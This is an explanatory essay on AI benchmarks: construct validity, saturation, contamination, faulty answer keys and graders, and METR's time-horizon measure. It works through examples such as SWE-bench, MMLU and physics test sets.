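# Benchmark saturation and measurability bias: why AI test scores drift away from the qualities that matter

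## What a benchmark score is and what people infer from it

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers and companies use to compare AI systems. Each system attempts the same tasks, a program or a person marks the results, and the developer publishes a single score, usually the percentage of tasks solved. These scores appear in launch announcements and research papers, and they also influence decisions outside research. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, cites a survey of 100 corporate chief information officers which found that firms had come to routinely consider external benchmark scores when choosing a model. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, also uses such results to help make decisions about the safety and release of its models, according to its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

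A benchmark is saturated when systems have improved so much that the best of them score close to the maximum, and the small gaps between their scores no longer give a reliable ranking. Benchmarks also cover some kinds of work far better than others. A program can check in seconds whether a sum is right or whether software runs, but nobody has an easy way to check whether advice was wise. Measurability bias is the resulting tendency to test, train for and report what is easy to score at the expense of what is hard.

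### One score from start to finish

Suppose a software firm wants to know whether an AI system can take over its bug fixing. The firm wants code that a project's maintainers, the people who decide which changes go in, would accept and keep. Psychologists, who began the formal study of tests for qualities that cannot be observed directly, call such a quality a construct. Testers have to measure a proxy instead, a quantity that stands in for the construct. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the construct it names, and it depends on every choice from the phenomenon to the task, the metric and finally the claim. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) traced these choices through 445 language-model benchmarks.

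*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) is a widely used benchmark for bug fixing. Its tasks come from the history of 12 popular open-source Python projects on GitHub, where users report bugs or request features in issues, and programmers respond with pull requests, which are proposed changes to the code. The team collected about 90,000 pull requests and kept those that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue, and that changed the project's tests, the small programs that check whether the software behaves correctly. It then ran the tests before and after each change and kept a task only if at least one test went from failing to passing. That left 2,294 tasks.

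This filter already shows measurability bias, in a mild and deliberate form. Jimenez and colleagues chose coding partly because it supplies verifiable tasks, meaning tasks whose result a program can check quickly and easily. They then had to discard every change that came without a test. Untangling confusing code or rewriting its documentation may help a project greatly, but the benchmark excludes such work because it doesn't make a failing test pass.

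In the test, the model receives the text of an issue, which averages 195 words, and the project's code from before the fix, which averages 438,000 lines. It produces a patch, a file of edits. A program applies the patch and runs two groups of tests that the model has not seen. The first group fails on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed. The second group, the regression tests, already passed and should still pass, which guards against a fix that breaks something else. The model gets credit only if every test passes, and it gets no extra credit for clear code.

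The score is the percentage of tasks solved in this way. Every task counts equally, whether the fix took one line or touched a dozen files, and whether the bug misplaced a label or corrupted someone's data. In 2023 the best model, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96%. The following year OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 of the tasks and kept 500 that passed as a cleaner subset, SWE-bench Verified. By February 2026 the best score on that subset was 80.9%, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The 1.96% and 80.9% scores are not directly comparable because they come from different task sets and different ways of running the model.

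Ganhotra describes an imaginary engineering director who reads "70% on SWE-bench Verified" in a vendor's slides, concludes that the model can handle incoming bug reports, and reorganises a team around it. The score shows only that the model's patches passed all the tests for 70% of 500 tasks from 12 public Python projects. The director is also assuming, among other things, that the firm's code resembles those projects and that a patch which passes the tests is worth keeping.

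METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, tested the second assumption with project maintainers. *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the test-passing patches written by AI agents from 2024 and 2025, even after METR adjusted for noise in the maintainers' decisions. At that rate, a score of 60% corresponds to about 30% of issues fixed to the maintainers' satisfaction. METR does not treat the gap as a fundamental limit on what the agents can do, because they had no chance to revise their work after comments, as a human contributor would.

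Field data, the records of how a system performs in real use, would come closer to answering the director's question. They would include how many of the assistant's patches the firm's programmers merged, how many they later reversed, and how many outages followed. Such records take months to gather, while the benchmark score is available on launch day.

### How exact the number is

Even as a measure of passing tests, 80.9% is an estimate. The 500 tasks are a sample of all the issues that could have gone into the benchmark, and another 500 would have produced a somewhat different score. The standard error expresses how far the score would typically move from one such sample to the next. For a proportion *p* on *n* tasks, it is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. With *p* = 0.809 and *n* = 500:

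√(0.809 × 0.191 / 500) ≈ 0.0176, or about 1.8 percentage points.

The range within two standard errors of the score is roughly 77% to 84%, and ranges built this way contain the underlying success rate about 95% of the time. The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of *n*, the number of tasks, so halving it takes four times as many tasks.

A lead of one or two points is weak evidence that one model is better than another. If two systems scoring near 80% each attempted a separate sample of 500 tasks, the standard error of the difference between their scores would be about 2.5 points. Leaderboard comparisons can be more precise because the systems attempt the same tasks, so an easy or hard sample affects them alike. But an analyst needs the task-by-task results as well as the two totals to take advantage of this.

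The formula treats the tasks as independent draws, but issues from the same project share code and conventions, so with only 12 projects the real uncertainty is probably larger. It also doesn't account for variation in test conditions. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) found that the computing resources of the test environment alone moved scores by more than the few points that often separate the leading models. Most benchmark papers don't include even this simple calculation. Bean and colleagues found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

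### From speech tests to leaderboards

Benchmarks first helped buyers choose between computers by running the same program on several machines, according to *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021). In AI research they appeared in the late 1950s, fell out of use in the 1970s and became popular only in the late 1980s, according to the essay *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*. By the mid-1980s many funders had stopped believing the field's promises, and Charles Wayne, a programme manager at DARPA, the US military's research agency, proposed to grade speech-recognition projects on shared datasets. The textbook chapter *Datasets* describes one result, TIMIT, which first appeared on CD-ROM in 1988 with recordings of 630 speakers and a fixed division into training data and test data. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) dates the first widely used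 benchmarks to these years. The novelty was reusing the same datasets to compare projects, as researchers had long divided data into training and test sets. Researchers who had objected to two tests a year were soon testing themselves every hour, and DARPA had the money and authority to make this arrangement, the Common Task Framework, a norm for the field, as *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) explains. In Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), poor results on a DARPA speech test in 1987 contributed to the funding shortage, whereas *Datasets* says the shortage came first and presents the tests as the way out of it.

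ImageNet, an image-recognition contest that ran every year from 2010 to 2017, gave all teams the same labelled photographs in 1,000 categories. In 2012 the only deep neural network in the contest, AlexNet, won with an error rate of 16.4%, about ten percentage points lower than the runner-up's. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019) notes that people commonly date the rise of deep learning from that result. By 2017 the winning error rate was 2.25%, against about 5% for a trained human, and the classification contest ended. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) judges its work essentially done. Language models changed the format of benchmarks, because one model can attempt almost any task that a user puts into words. Developers began to report scores on broad collections such as MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions at college level, and leaderboards merged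 many tests into a single ranking. Scores also rose faster. On the public part of SWE-Bench Pro, a successor to SWE-bench Verified, the best models went from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who has written a book on benchmarks, calls them "the mistake that made machine learning", a phrase Quanta Magazine quoted in October 2026. The mistake was to break a statistical rule found in textbooks, that researchers should leave test data untouched until the end. Repeated testing lets them tune a model, knowingly or not, to the quirks of those particular examples. The field instead put its test sets on the internet and let everyone try as often as they liked. In the essay *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt accepts the usual criticisms of benchmarks but concludes that they drove progress. Competition on a shared test identified better methods,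 and the models' rankings carried over from one dataset to another even where their scores did not.

The evidence for this comes largely from image datasets. *Datasets* reports that when Recht and colleagues rebuilt the ImageNet test set using the original procedure, every model's accuracy fell by an amount equal to about five years of progress, but the models that had done better on the old images also did better on the new ones. Other researchers built ImageNot, a dataset the same size as ImageNet but as different from it as possible. They trained the main model designs of the period on it from scratch and got the same ranking. Researchers could therefore use a leaderboard to find the better design, even though its percentages meant little outside the dataset. This is a problem for the engineering director's inference, which relied on the percentage.

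Hardt doubts that even the rankings are still reliable. ImageNet contestants trained on the same pictures, but language models train on vast and differing collections of web text, so a weaker model may score higher because its training included more material like the test. One remedy in Hardt's essay is to give every model the same task-specific training before comparing them. On leaderboards that combine many tests, adding a weak model can also change the order at the top.

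### Three faults that look alike

When a score misleads, critics tend to call the benchmark broken. The word covers three separate faults, each with its own remedy.

A test may fail to match its construct from the day it is released, regardless of how capable the systems are. The maintainers' verdict on test-passing patches is one sign of this mismatch, and in that case the score overstates the model's ability. Hidden tests can also understate it by requiring something that the task description omits. In *What the Specification Did Not Say*, Ding (2026) examined SWE-Milestone, a coding benchmark with 98 graded milestones, and found that 25 had a test that depended on a name or file path which the description did not state and an agent could not have inferred. Units of code with such a dependency failed in 80.6% of runs, compared with 48.4% for similar units without one. Removing the affected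 tests changed scores but not the order of the leaderboard, which is much as one would expect from Hardt's account. Fixing this kind of mismatch requires better tasks or a better grader.

Even an excellent benchmark can saturate. Once the best systems score near the ceiling, the gaps between them shrink to the size of the standard error, and their ranking depends largely on luck. MNIST, a 1998 collection of handwritten digits, still measures digit recognition well enough, but the best models now fail on only a few unusual examples, so comparing them requires a harder test. The ceiling may also lie below 100%, because faulty tests can make some tasks practically unsolvable. Scores then level off early, and the plateau looks like a limit of the models.

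Inflation means that scores rise for reasons other than the ability being tested. A commonly suspected cause is contamination, the presence of test questions, answers or close variants in a model's training data. It can occur at any level of difficulty. Suppose a model can solve 10% of a benchmark without memorisation and has memorised the answers to a random third of it. It will score 40%, even if the tasks are sound and the benchmark is far from saturated. Pressure to score well makes inflation more likely. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. New tasks created after the model's training can help detect inflation, but a lower score on them doesn't prove it. For example, accuracy fell on the rebuilt ImageNet test because the new images differed slightly from the old ones, not because of repeated testing.

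By early 2026 SWE-bench Verified showed signs of all three. Its tests rejected some correct patches, the best score had risen only six points in six months, and OpenAI found that every leading model it probed could reproduce some of the solutions or task details from memory. The faulty tests lowered scores and the leaked answers raised them. Models that had seen a task were also more likely to supply the unstated details that its tests required. The 80.9% could therefore be higher or lower than the share of issues the same model would have fixed if the tasks had been fair and new to it.

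## When a benchmark does not test the ability it names

In the early 1950s, a committee of the American Psychological Association tried to work out what psychologists should investigate before they publish a test. Psychologists usually compared a test with an accepted outside measure, but qualities such as anxiety had no such measure. Two of the committee's members, Cronbach and Meehl (1955), explained how to validate a test without one in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*.

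In one of Cronbach and Meehl's examples, scores on a test have a correlation of 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and is near 0 when two measures show no tendency to rise and fall together.) Someone who only wants to predict sweating needs nothing more than this correlation. But a psychologist who claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety has to address other explanations, such as that it measures academic ambition. If it did, the scores should also correlate with students' career aims, and a lack of correlation would count against that explanation. For Cronbach and Meehl, a claim about what a test measures depends on many such results.

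### Four kinds of evidence

Content validity is how fully a benchmark's tasks cover the ability it names. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that students take without calculators. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score is weak evidence of how well a model handles awkward numbers.

Criterion validity is agreement with an outside measure that people already accept. METR checked for this when it compared SWE-bench results with maintainers' decisions. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared models' answers to a personality questionnaire with ratings of 2,500 of their responses to other prompts, and found that the two diverged. The researchers used human ratings as the main standard because AI judges might share biases with the models they were rating.

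Convergent validity is agreement between tests of the same construct. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, gives the example of two mathematics benchmarks, MATH and FrontierMath. A model that is above average on one should be above average on the other.

A test has discriminant validity if it does not correlate too strongly with tests of other constructs. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, argued that a new test needs both convergent and discriminant evidence. Their classic example of failure is a test of social intelligence, with parts on memory for faces, sense of humour and recognising mental states. These parts correlated at only 0.23 to 0.31 with one another, but at 0.31 to 0.48 with the matching parts of an ordinary test of mental alertness. The scores therefore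 gave no reason to treat social intelligence as a separate ability.

### What benchmark papers report

Bean and colleagues looked for such evidence in published benchmarks. They used a keyword search to narrow 46,114 papers from six leading machine learning and language processing conferences, published between 2018 and 2024, to 2,189. A language model screened out most of these. Then 29 experts read the remaining 522 and kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. The experts recorded how each paper defined its construct, chose its tasks, scored the answers and supported its claims. Two reviewers independently assessed a sample of 46 papers. Their agreement was moderate (0.52, where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance), so the counts are approximate.

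About 22% of the papers did not define what they measured. Of those that did, nearly half measured something whose definition is contested, such as "harmlessness". Convenience sampling, or using whatever data is readily available, supplied all the tasks in 12% of the benchmarks and some in another 27%. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Few used statistical tests, and only 53% offered any evidence of construct validity.

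A benchmark can be valid even if its paper doesn't show that it is. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, generally valid for grade-school maths, although its creators published no analysis of the models' errors. They are more doubtful that a GSM8K score is evidence of logical reasoning in general.

They make eight recommendations. Developers should define the construct and its parts, keep unrelated skills out of the score, choose a representative sample of tasks, and state the weaknesses of any data they reuse. They should also prepare for contamination, use statistical tests, analyse the models' errors, and explain why the benchmark supports their claims. The recommendation about unrelated skills applies widely, because 21% of the benchmarks require a structured output format that can be difficult in itself. A developer can test formatting separately,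 or let the model try again after a formatting mistake. Error analysis provides a further check, because if most failures on a reasoning test are formatting mistakes, the test is largely measuring something other than reasoning.

### Benchmarks that share a label

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested directly whether benchmarks with similar aims rank models similarly. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 for capabilities and 39 for safety. Because developers use inconsistent terms for what their benchmarks measure, the team first gave benchmarks with similar aims a common label, such as "reasoning" or "refusal". They then ranked the models on each benchmark and calculated the Spearman correlation between the rankings for every pair of benchmarks. The correlation is 1 when two benchmarks put the models in the same order and −1 when one order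 is the reverse of the other. If the labels are accurate, correlations should be high between benchmarks with the same label (convergence) and lower between benchmarks with different labels (discrimination). The team dropped eight benchmarks from this analysis, four because the top model barely differed from the median one and four because the rankings seemed to depend on how models formatted their answers.

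For refusal of harmful requests, detection of unsafe content, and bias, many correlations between safety benchmarks with the same label were close to zero or negative. A company that reports a single refusal benchmark could therefore look safer or less safe than a rival depending on which one it picked, so a buyer can't treat one refusal score as a substitute for another. Desai and colleagues don't conclude that these benchmarks are badly made, since a safety concept may have several independent parts. They compare such a concept to the Apgar score for newborn babies, which adds up five signs of health that need not correlate.

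The capability benchmarks had the opposite problem. Benchmarks for the same ability agreed with each other, but, except in summarisation, they mostly failed to distinguish that ability from others. The rankings on a reasoning benchmark typically agreed with those on a knowledge benchmark about as well as with those on another reasoning benchmark.

Some benchmarks appear to measure something other than the ability they name. BBQ, a test of social bias, includes a passage in which Maria and John often go to the gym together, and then asks who is strong. The correct answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information to tell. A biased model might answer "John", but a model that reasons poorly might too, so better reasoning can raise the score without any change in bias. BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with the reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by an average of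 0.15 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). According to Desai and colleagues, BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result in recent commercial model releases.

The same method can also support a benchmark's label. OR-Bench measures over-refusal, which means turning down harmless requests. Its scores correlated much more strongly with other over-refusal benchmarks than with any of the capability groups the team tried.

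### Does correlation prove a general ability?

A defender of the capability benchmarks could reply that the labels hardly matter. If tests of reasoning, knowledge and comprehension rank models alike, they may all measure one general ability, much as some psychologists infer general intelligence from the correlations between mental tests. Kearns discusses a 2024 study in which Ilić and Gignac found a general factor that accounted for about 66% of the variation in scores across 591 language models. They named it "Artificial General Ability".

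But two tests can also agree because they share a format. Campbell and Fiske describe a study in which schoolchildren rated one another's courtesy and honesty. The two ratings correlated at 0.74, but the courtesy ratings correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. Most of the agreement apparently came from the shared method. Desai and colleagues found a similar effect in AI benchmarks. Among their tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared scoring format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as a shared label. When they grouped the scoring formats into just two categories, judged by a language model or not, a shared label no longer predicted higher agreement.

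Models can also do well on the same tests because of how developers built and trained them. Kearns tried to separate this influence from capabilities with a statistical model that combines two existing approaches. Psychologists use latent factor models, which explain many test scores by a few hidden abilities. AI researchers use scaling laws, which predict performance from the size of a model or the computing power used to train it. In simplified notation, the combined version, called the structured capabilities model, is:

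scores = *L* × *f* + *e*

*f* = *w* × log(*n*) + *u*

Here *f* is a short list of hidden capabilities, *L* records how much each task depends on each capability, and *e* is error specific to a task. In the second line, the capabilities depend partly on *n*, the number of parameters (adjustable values) in a language model, and *u* covers differences in capability that size does not explain. Kearns also transformed the scores so that they could follow an S-shaped curve that starts at the level of random guessing and flattens near 100%.

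Kearns analyzed the results of 4,395 openly available models on 19 groups of tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a benchmark of puzzles that test logic, language and common sense. An ordinary factor model produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks shared and rose with model size. In the structured model, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Adding size also improved two standard measures that balance fit against complexity. Kearns concludes that the supposed general ability is best explained as a stand-in for size.

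The results support a weaker conclusion. When Kearns applied the S-shaped curve but left size out, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%, so the curve alone seems to have broken up the dominant factor. Removing the trend with size from the scores lowered the average correlation between tasks only from 0.64 to 0.48, so size leaves much of the agreement unexplained. The structured model predicted held-out tasks with a lower average error than a method based on scaling laws (1.16 against 1.47), but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.64). Removing the effect of size may also remove real differences in ability, since a larger model may be better at reasoning.

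Correlated scores don't prove that a general ability exists, though one may well exist. Even if it does, that wouldn't show that a particular benchmark measures the ability it names. BBQ accuracy, for example, could measure general ability very well but still be a poor measure of bias. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) argues that developers should set out a theory of which abilities should correlate and which should not, then check it against the scores. They still need to do this when they average several benchmarks, which matters for the combined capability scales discussed later.

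### Wrong keys, strict graders and shortcuts

Even when a benchmark covers the right ability, faulty questions or answer keys can make its scores wrong. *CMT-Benchmark* has 50 questions on condensed-matter theory, the physics of solids and liquids. Physicists reviewed all of them for *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) and found a faulty question or answer key in 30. After they repaired 29 and dropped one, the score of GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model, rose from 61.0% to 87.2%.

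Over-strict graders also lower scores. PHYBench, another physics benchmark, uses a program that compares the model's formula with the one in the answer key. For the tension in a rope, GPT-5.6-Sol answered *P*/(3√6) and the key had √6*P*/18. The two are equal, but the program gave no credit. The physicists examined 56 questions on which the grader had rejected every answer from the model. They blamed the grader for 40, the question or key for 13, and the model for 3.

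Across six physics benchmarks, Ansari and colleagues attributed 19 of 308 faults to the model. This is a share of the faults they found, so it doesn't measure how often the benchmarks are wrong overall. On four of the six, the physicists looked only at questions that the model had apparently failed, so they would have missed any wrong answer key that gave the model undeserved credit.

The corrected scores also need careful interpretation. On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, GPT-5.6-Sol rose from 47.3% to 78.7%, but the number of questions fell from 202 to 116. The model had about 95 correct answers before the correction and 91 after it, so the gain comes from removing questions. If the removed questions were faulty, the higher score is fairer, but it comes from a smaller set of questions and so isn't directly comparable with the original. The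 result for *CMT-Benchmark* is easier to interpret because the correction kept nearly all its questions.

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, reviewed all 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam. They accepted 668 unchanged, corrected 1,143 and could not settle the remaining 689. Eight models gained an average of 7 to 10 percentage points on the revised version, and 30 to 40 points on items where the original question or answer was wrong. Language models attempted the questions and suggested repairs during the review, which could have tilted some corrections towards answers that models tend to give, although human experts made the final decisions.

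Hard benchmarks are especially likely to contain wrong labels if their developers select items that models fail. Suppose 5% of the items in a collection are mislabelled, and a model gets 80% of the correctly labelled items right and fails all the mislabelled ones. If the developer keeps only the items the model failed, about 21% of the new benchmark will be mislabelled. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) reports that a human annotator found wrong labels on 41% of the images in a sample from ImageNet-Hard, a difficult image-recognition benchmark.

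Such errors also spread, because developers copy old labels into new benchmarks. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) describes a way to find them from patterns in models' answers. Of the items the method flagged, 81% were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the rest. A reviewer with limited time could check the flagged items first.

Shortcuts, by contrast, raise scores. A shortcut is a clue that lets a model choose the right answer without using the ability under test. In CV-Bench, a test of visual understanding, some questions ask which of two objects is closer. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) found that "books" was the right answer in 60 of the 64 such questions where it was one of the objects. A model that had learned this pattern could answer most of those 64 questions correctly without looking at the picture.

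MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of questions about images, offers ten possible answers to each question, so random guessing would score about 10%. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports 51% accuracy from the answer options alone. A model may still be able to solve many of the same items properly when it sees them in full, so this doesn't mean that ordinary scores are 51 points too high. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) found that models sometimes infer the missing question and then solve it, which takes skill, though perhaps not the skill the benchmark names.

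The same benchmark can penalize correct answers and reward shortcuts. RVL-CDIP tests whether a model can sort scanned documents, many of them from litigation, into categories. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) estimates that 10.5% of its labels are wrong. If the same proportion applies to the test set, a model that always chose the correct category would score only about 89.5%. Yet one published result is 98.8%, which a model could reach only by reproducing most of the wrong labels. A model can do this without understanding the documents, because about 35% of the test pages have a near-duplicate in the training data and 92% of the documents carry an identification code that is associated with the label. A classifier using only these codes was 69% accurate.

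## How benchmarks saturate and what replaces them

In about five years, MMLU, a set of college-level multiple-choice questions, went from being a hard test to one that no longer separated the best models. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, compared with 25% for random guessing. GPT-4 reached 86.4% in 2023, GPT-4o 88.7% in 2024 and GPT-4.1 90.2% in 2025. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) puts the practical ceiling at about 93%, because around 6.5% of the questions contain errors. AI companies have since stopped reporting MMLU scores.

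Lee suggests that the leading models' MMLU scores are now so close that the differences could be random noise. Sampling error alone is too small to explain the differences. With 14,042 questions, the standard error of the difference between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 is under 0.4 points, about a quarter of the 1.5-point gap between them. But other kinds of noise, such as the wording of the prompt or wrong answer keys, don't shrink as a test gets longer. Whether MMLU is saturated therefore depends on how much of this noise an analyst allows for.

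### A definition and an index

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score achievable in practice. If the top models' scores cluster well below that ceiling, the benchmark has only stagnated. Stagnation may come from a limit that current models share, from noise, or from a flaw in the benchmark, and it can end. In their slides for the paper, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) give the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, as an example.

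This definition does not depend on human performance. A test could still rank the leading models even if all of them beat people on it.

To put a number on saturation, Akhtar and colleagues compare the best score on a leaderboard, *s*₁, with the fifth best, *s*₅:

*m* = *n*^α

*R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / √( *s*₁(1 − *s*₁)/*m* + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅)/*m* )

*S* = exp(−*R*²)

Here *n* is the number of questions and *R* is the gap between the two models divided by its standard error. The index *S* is 1 when the gap is zero and falls towards 0 as the gap grows. The effective sample size, *m*, is unusual. Akhtar and colleagues set α to 0.5, which makes *m* the square root of *n*, so a test with 10,000 questions counts as if it had 100.

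Suppose the best model scores 93% on such a test and the fifth best scores 90%. The result depends almost entirely on α:

| α | Effective questions | Standard error of the gap | *R* | *S* | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 39.4 points | 0.08 | 0.99 | very high |
| 0.5 | 100 | 3.9 points | 0.76 | 0.56 | moderate |
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.39 points | 7.6 | almost 0 | very low |

Akhtar and colleagues chose the middle setting, the square root, because their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and the largest would hardly ever count as saturated at full size. The MMLU example gives another reason to discount large tests, but neither reason favors the square root in particular. When the team used the full sample instead, the order of its 60 benchmarks from most to least saturated stayed much the same (a Spearman correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3% kept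 the same label. The index is therefore more reliable for ranking benchmarks by saturation than for counting how many are saturated.

The labels also fit poorly with ordinary significance testing. Akhtar and colleagues treat the top models as statistically alike when *R* is 1.96 or less, the usual 95% threshold. But an *R* of 1.96 gives an *S* of 0.02, which they label low saturation. The "high" label starts at an *S* of 0.7, which requires an *R* below about 0.6.

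The reduced sample size has the opposite effect on long benchmarks. With 10,000 questions, it makes the standard error ten times as large, so a benchmark can be labeled "high saturation" even when the first and fifth models are almost six ordinary standard errors apart. The two effects cancel at about 116 questions. Longer benchmarks can be labeled "high saturation" despite gaps that are significant under a conventional significance test, while shorter ones can miss the label even when their gaps are not significant.

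Using the full sample would not be enough to fix the index. If five models were equally good and their errors were independent, chance alone would put the highest score an average of 1.64 standard errors of the difference above the lowest. An *R* of that size gives an *S* of about 0.07, so a test that could not separate the models at all would typically count as having low saturation.

The index also doesn't measure half of the definition, how close scores are to the ceiling. Akhtar and colleagues use the best score so far as a stand-in for the ceiling, so the top model is always at the ceiling. Five models bunched at 30% can therefore get as high an index as five bunched at 95%. They acknowledge this and warn against reading a cluster of low scores as a solved task. A high *S* is evidence that scores are bunched, but someone still has to look at the scores to decide whether the benchmark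 is saturated or has merely stagnated.

### Sixty benchmarks compared

To find benchmarks in active use, the team listed 190 from 61 reports that major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. It kept text-only benchmarks that appeared in at least five reports and had clear scoring and a reasonably current leaderboard. It then added some that were widely cited and others that filled gaps, such as multilingual tests. Of the final 60, 29 had high or very high saturation, including 14 with an index of at least 0.9.

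Saturation was somewhat more common among older benchmarks, affecting 54.5% of those more than five years old and 42.9% of those released in the previous two years. The paper's abstract reports that rates rise with age, but this raw trend was not statistically significant. In a regression that considered several features at once, though, age had one of the most consistent associations with saturation. The selection of benchmarks may also have weakened the trend, because the study needed current leaderboards and companies stop reporting saturated benchmarks, as they did with MMLU. The figure for young benchmarks is more striking than the trend, since more than four in ten had lost much of their power to separate the top models within two years.

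Test size was the other consistent predictor, and longer tests were less saturated. Part of this result is arithmetic, because the index is calculated using test size. If the models in the earlier example had scored 93% and 90% on 100 questions instead of 10,000, *S* would have been 0.94 instead of 0.56. The association would therefore appear even if length had no effect on how quickly models' scores converge. Akhtar and colleagues' advice to use longer tests is still sound for detecting small differences.

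They found no meaningful difference in saturation between public benchmarks and those with private test sets, and Akhtar and Reuel list private test sets among the "myths" about preventing saturation. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. If the true saturation rate among private benchmarks were 50%, the standard error for a sample of four would be 25 percentage points, so the comparison could easily miss a large benefit. Private tests mainly keep answers out of training data, and even a test with no leaks will saturate if models get better at the work.

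The comparison between multiple-choice and open-ended benchmarks was more balanced, with 28 of one and 31 of the other, and again showed no meaningful difference. Multilingual benchmarks looked less saturated than English-only ones, but they were also younger, averaging 33 months against 49. Expert-built benchmarks were less saturated than others of similar age. This is the most encouraging result for designers, although the groups differed in age overall and the study can't show that expert work caused the difference.

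### Measuring ability in hours

When a benchmark saturates, its successor has a new scale, and a score of 45% on the new test has no clear relation to 90% on the old one. METR's time horizon avoids this by measuring all tasks in a common unit, the time they take skilled humans. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50%.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses 170 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, which takes a person three seconds, is to pick out the shell script from four file names. An eight-hour task is to speed up a program for testing trading strategies by rewriting parts of it for graphics chips. Skilled professionals made more than 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours, and the team used the geometric mean of the successful times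 as each task's length. For 21 tasks, it used researchers' estimates instead.

Each model then attempted each task about eight times. To turn the results into a horizon, Kwa and colleagues fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 100% on short tasks to near 0% on long ones:

probability of success = σ( β × (log *h* − log *t*) ), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

*t* is the time a human takes to do the task, while *h* and β are fitted for each model. When *t* equals *h*, the expression in brackets is zero and the probability is 50%, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. β determines how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. For a model with a two-hour horizon and a β of 0.86, the curve gives an 80% chance of success on tasks of 24 minutes and a 20% chance on tasks of ten hours. That slope is typical, as Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were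 four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

A two-hour time horizon means that a model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people two hours. The model usually finishes much faster than a person would, and its chance of success varies from task to task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives results for GPT-5 on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to its horizon. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times also come from people new to the project. On a set of METR's own code changes, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code.

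GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3, released in 2025, had one of 110 minutes. Over that period the longest horizon doubled every 207 days (95% confidence interval: 166 to 240 days). Kwa and colleagues are more confident in this rate than in any one model's horizon, because if the sampled tasks are easy for their length, every model's horizon is overestimated but the growth rate hardly changes.

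A later reanalysis by ErnestScribbler (2026), *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, supports METR's trend after allowing for uncertainty in the human times and for failed human attempts, which the original calculation ignores. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were less stable. Including failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and an error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, which would make the long tasks seem shorter than they are and lead METR to underestimate how fast horizons are growing.

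A model's time horizon can double steadily without its ability growing steadily. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated the difficulty of 228 tasks from the results of 26 AI systems and compared it with how long the tasks take humans. Among tasks that take humans between about two and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for the systems. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Models moving through the two-to-30-minute range would seem to improve unusually fast.

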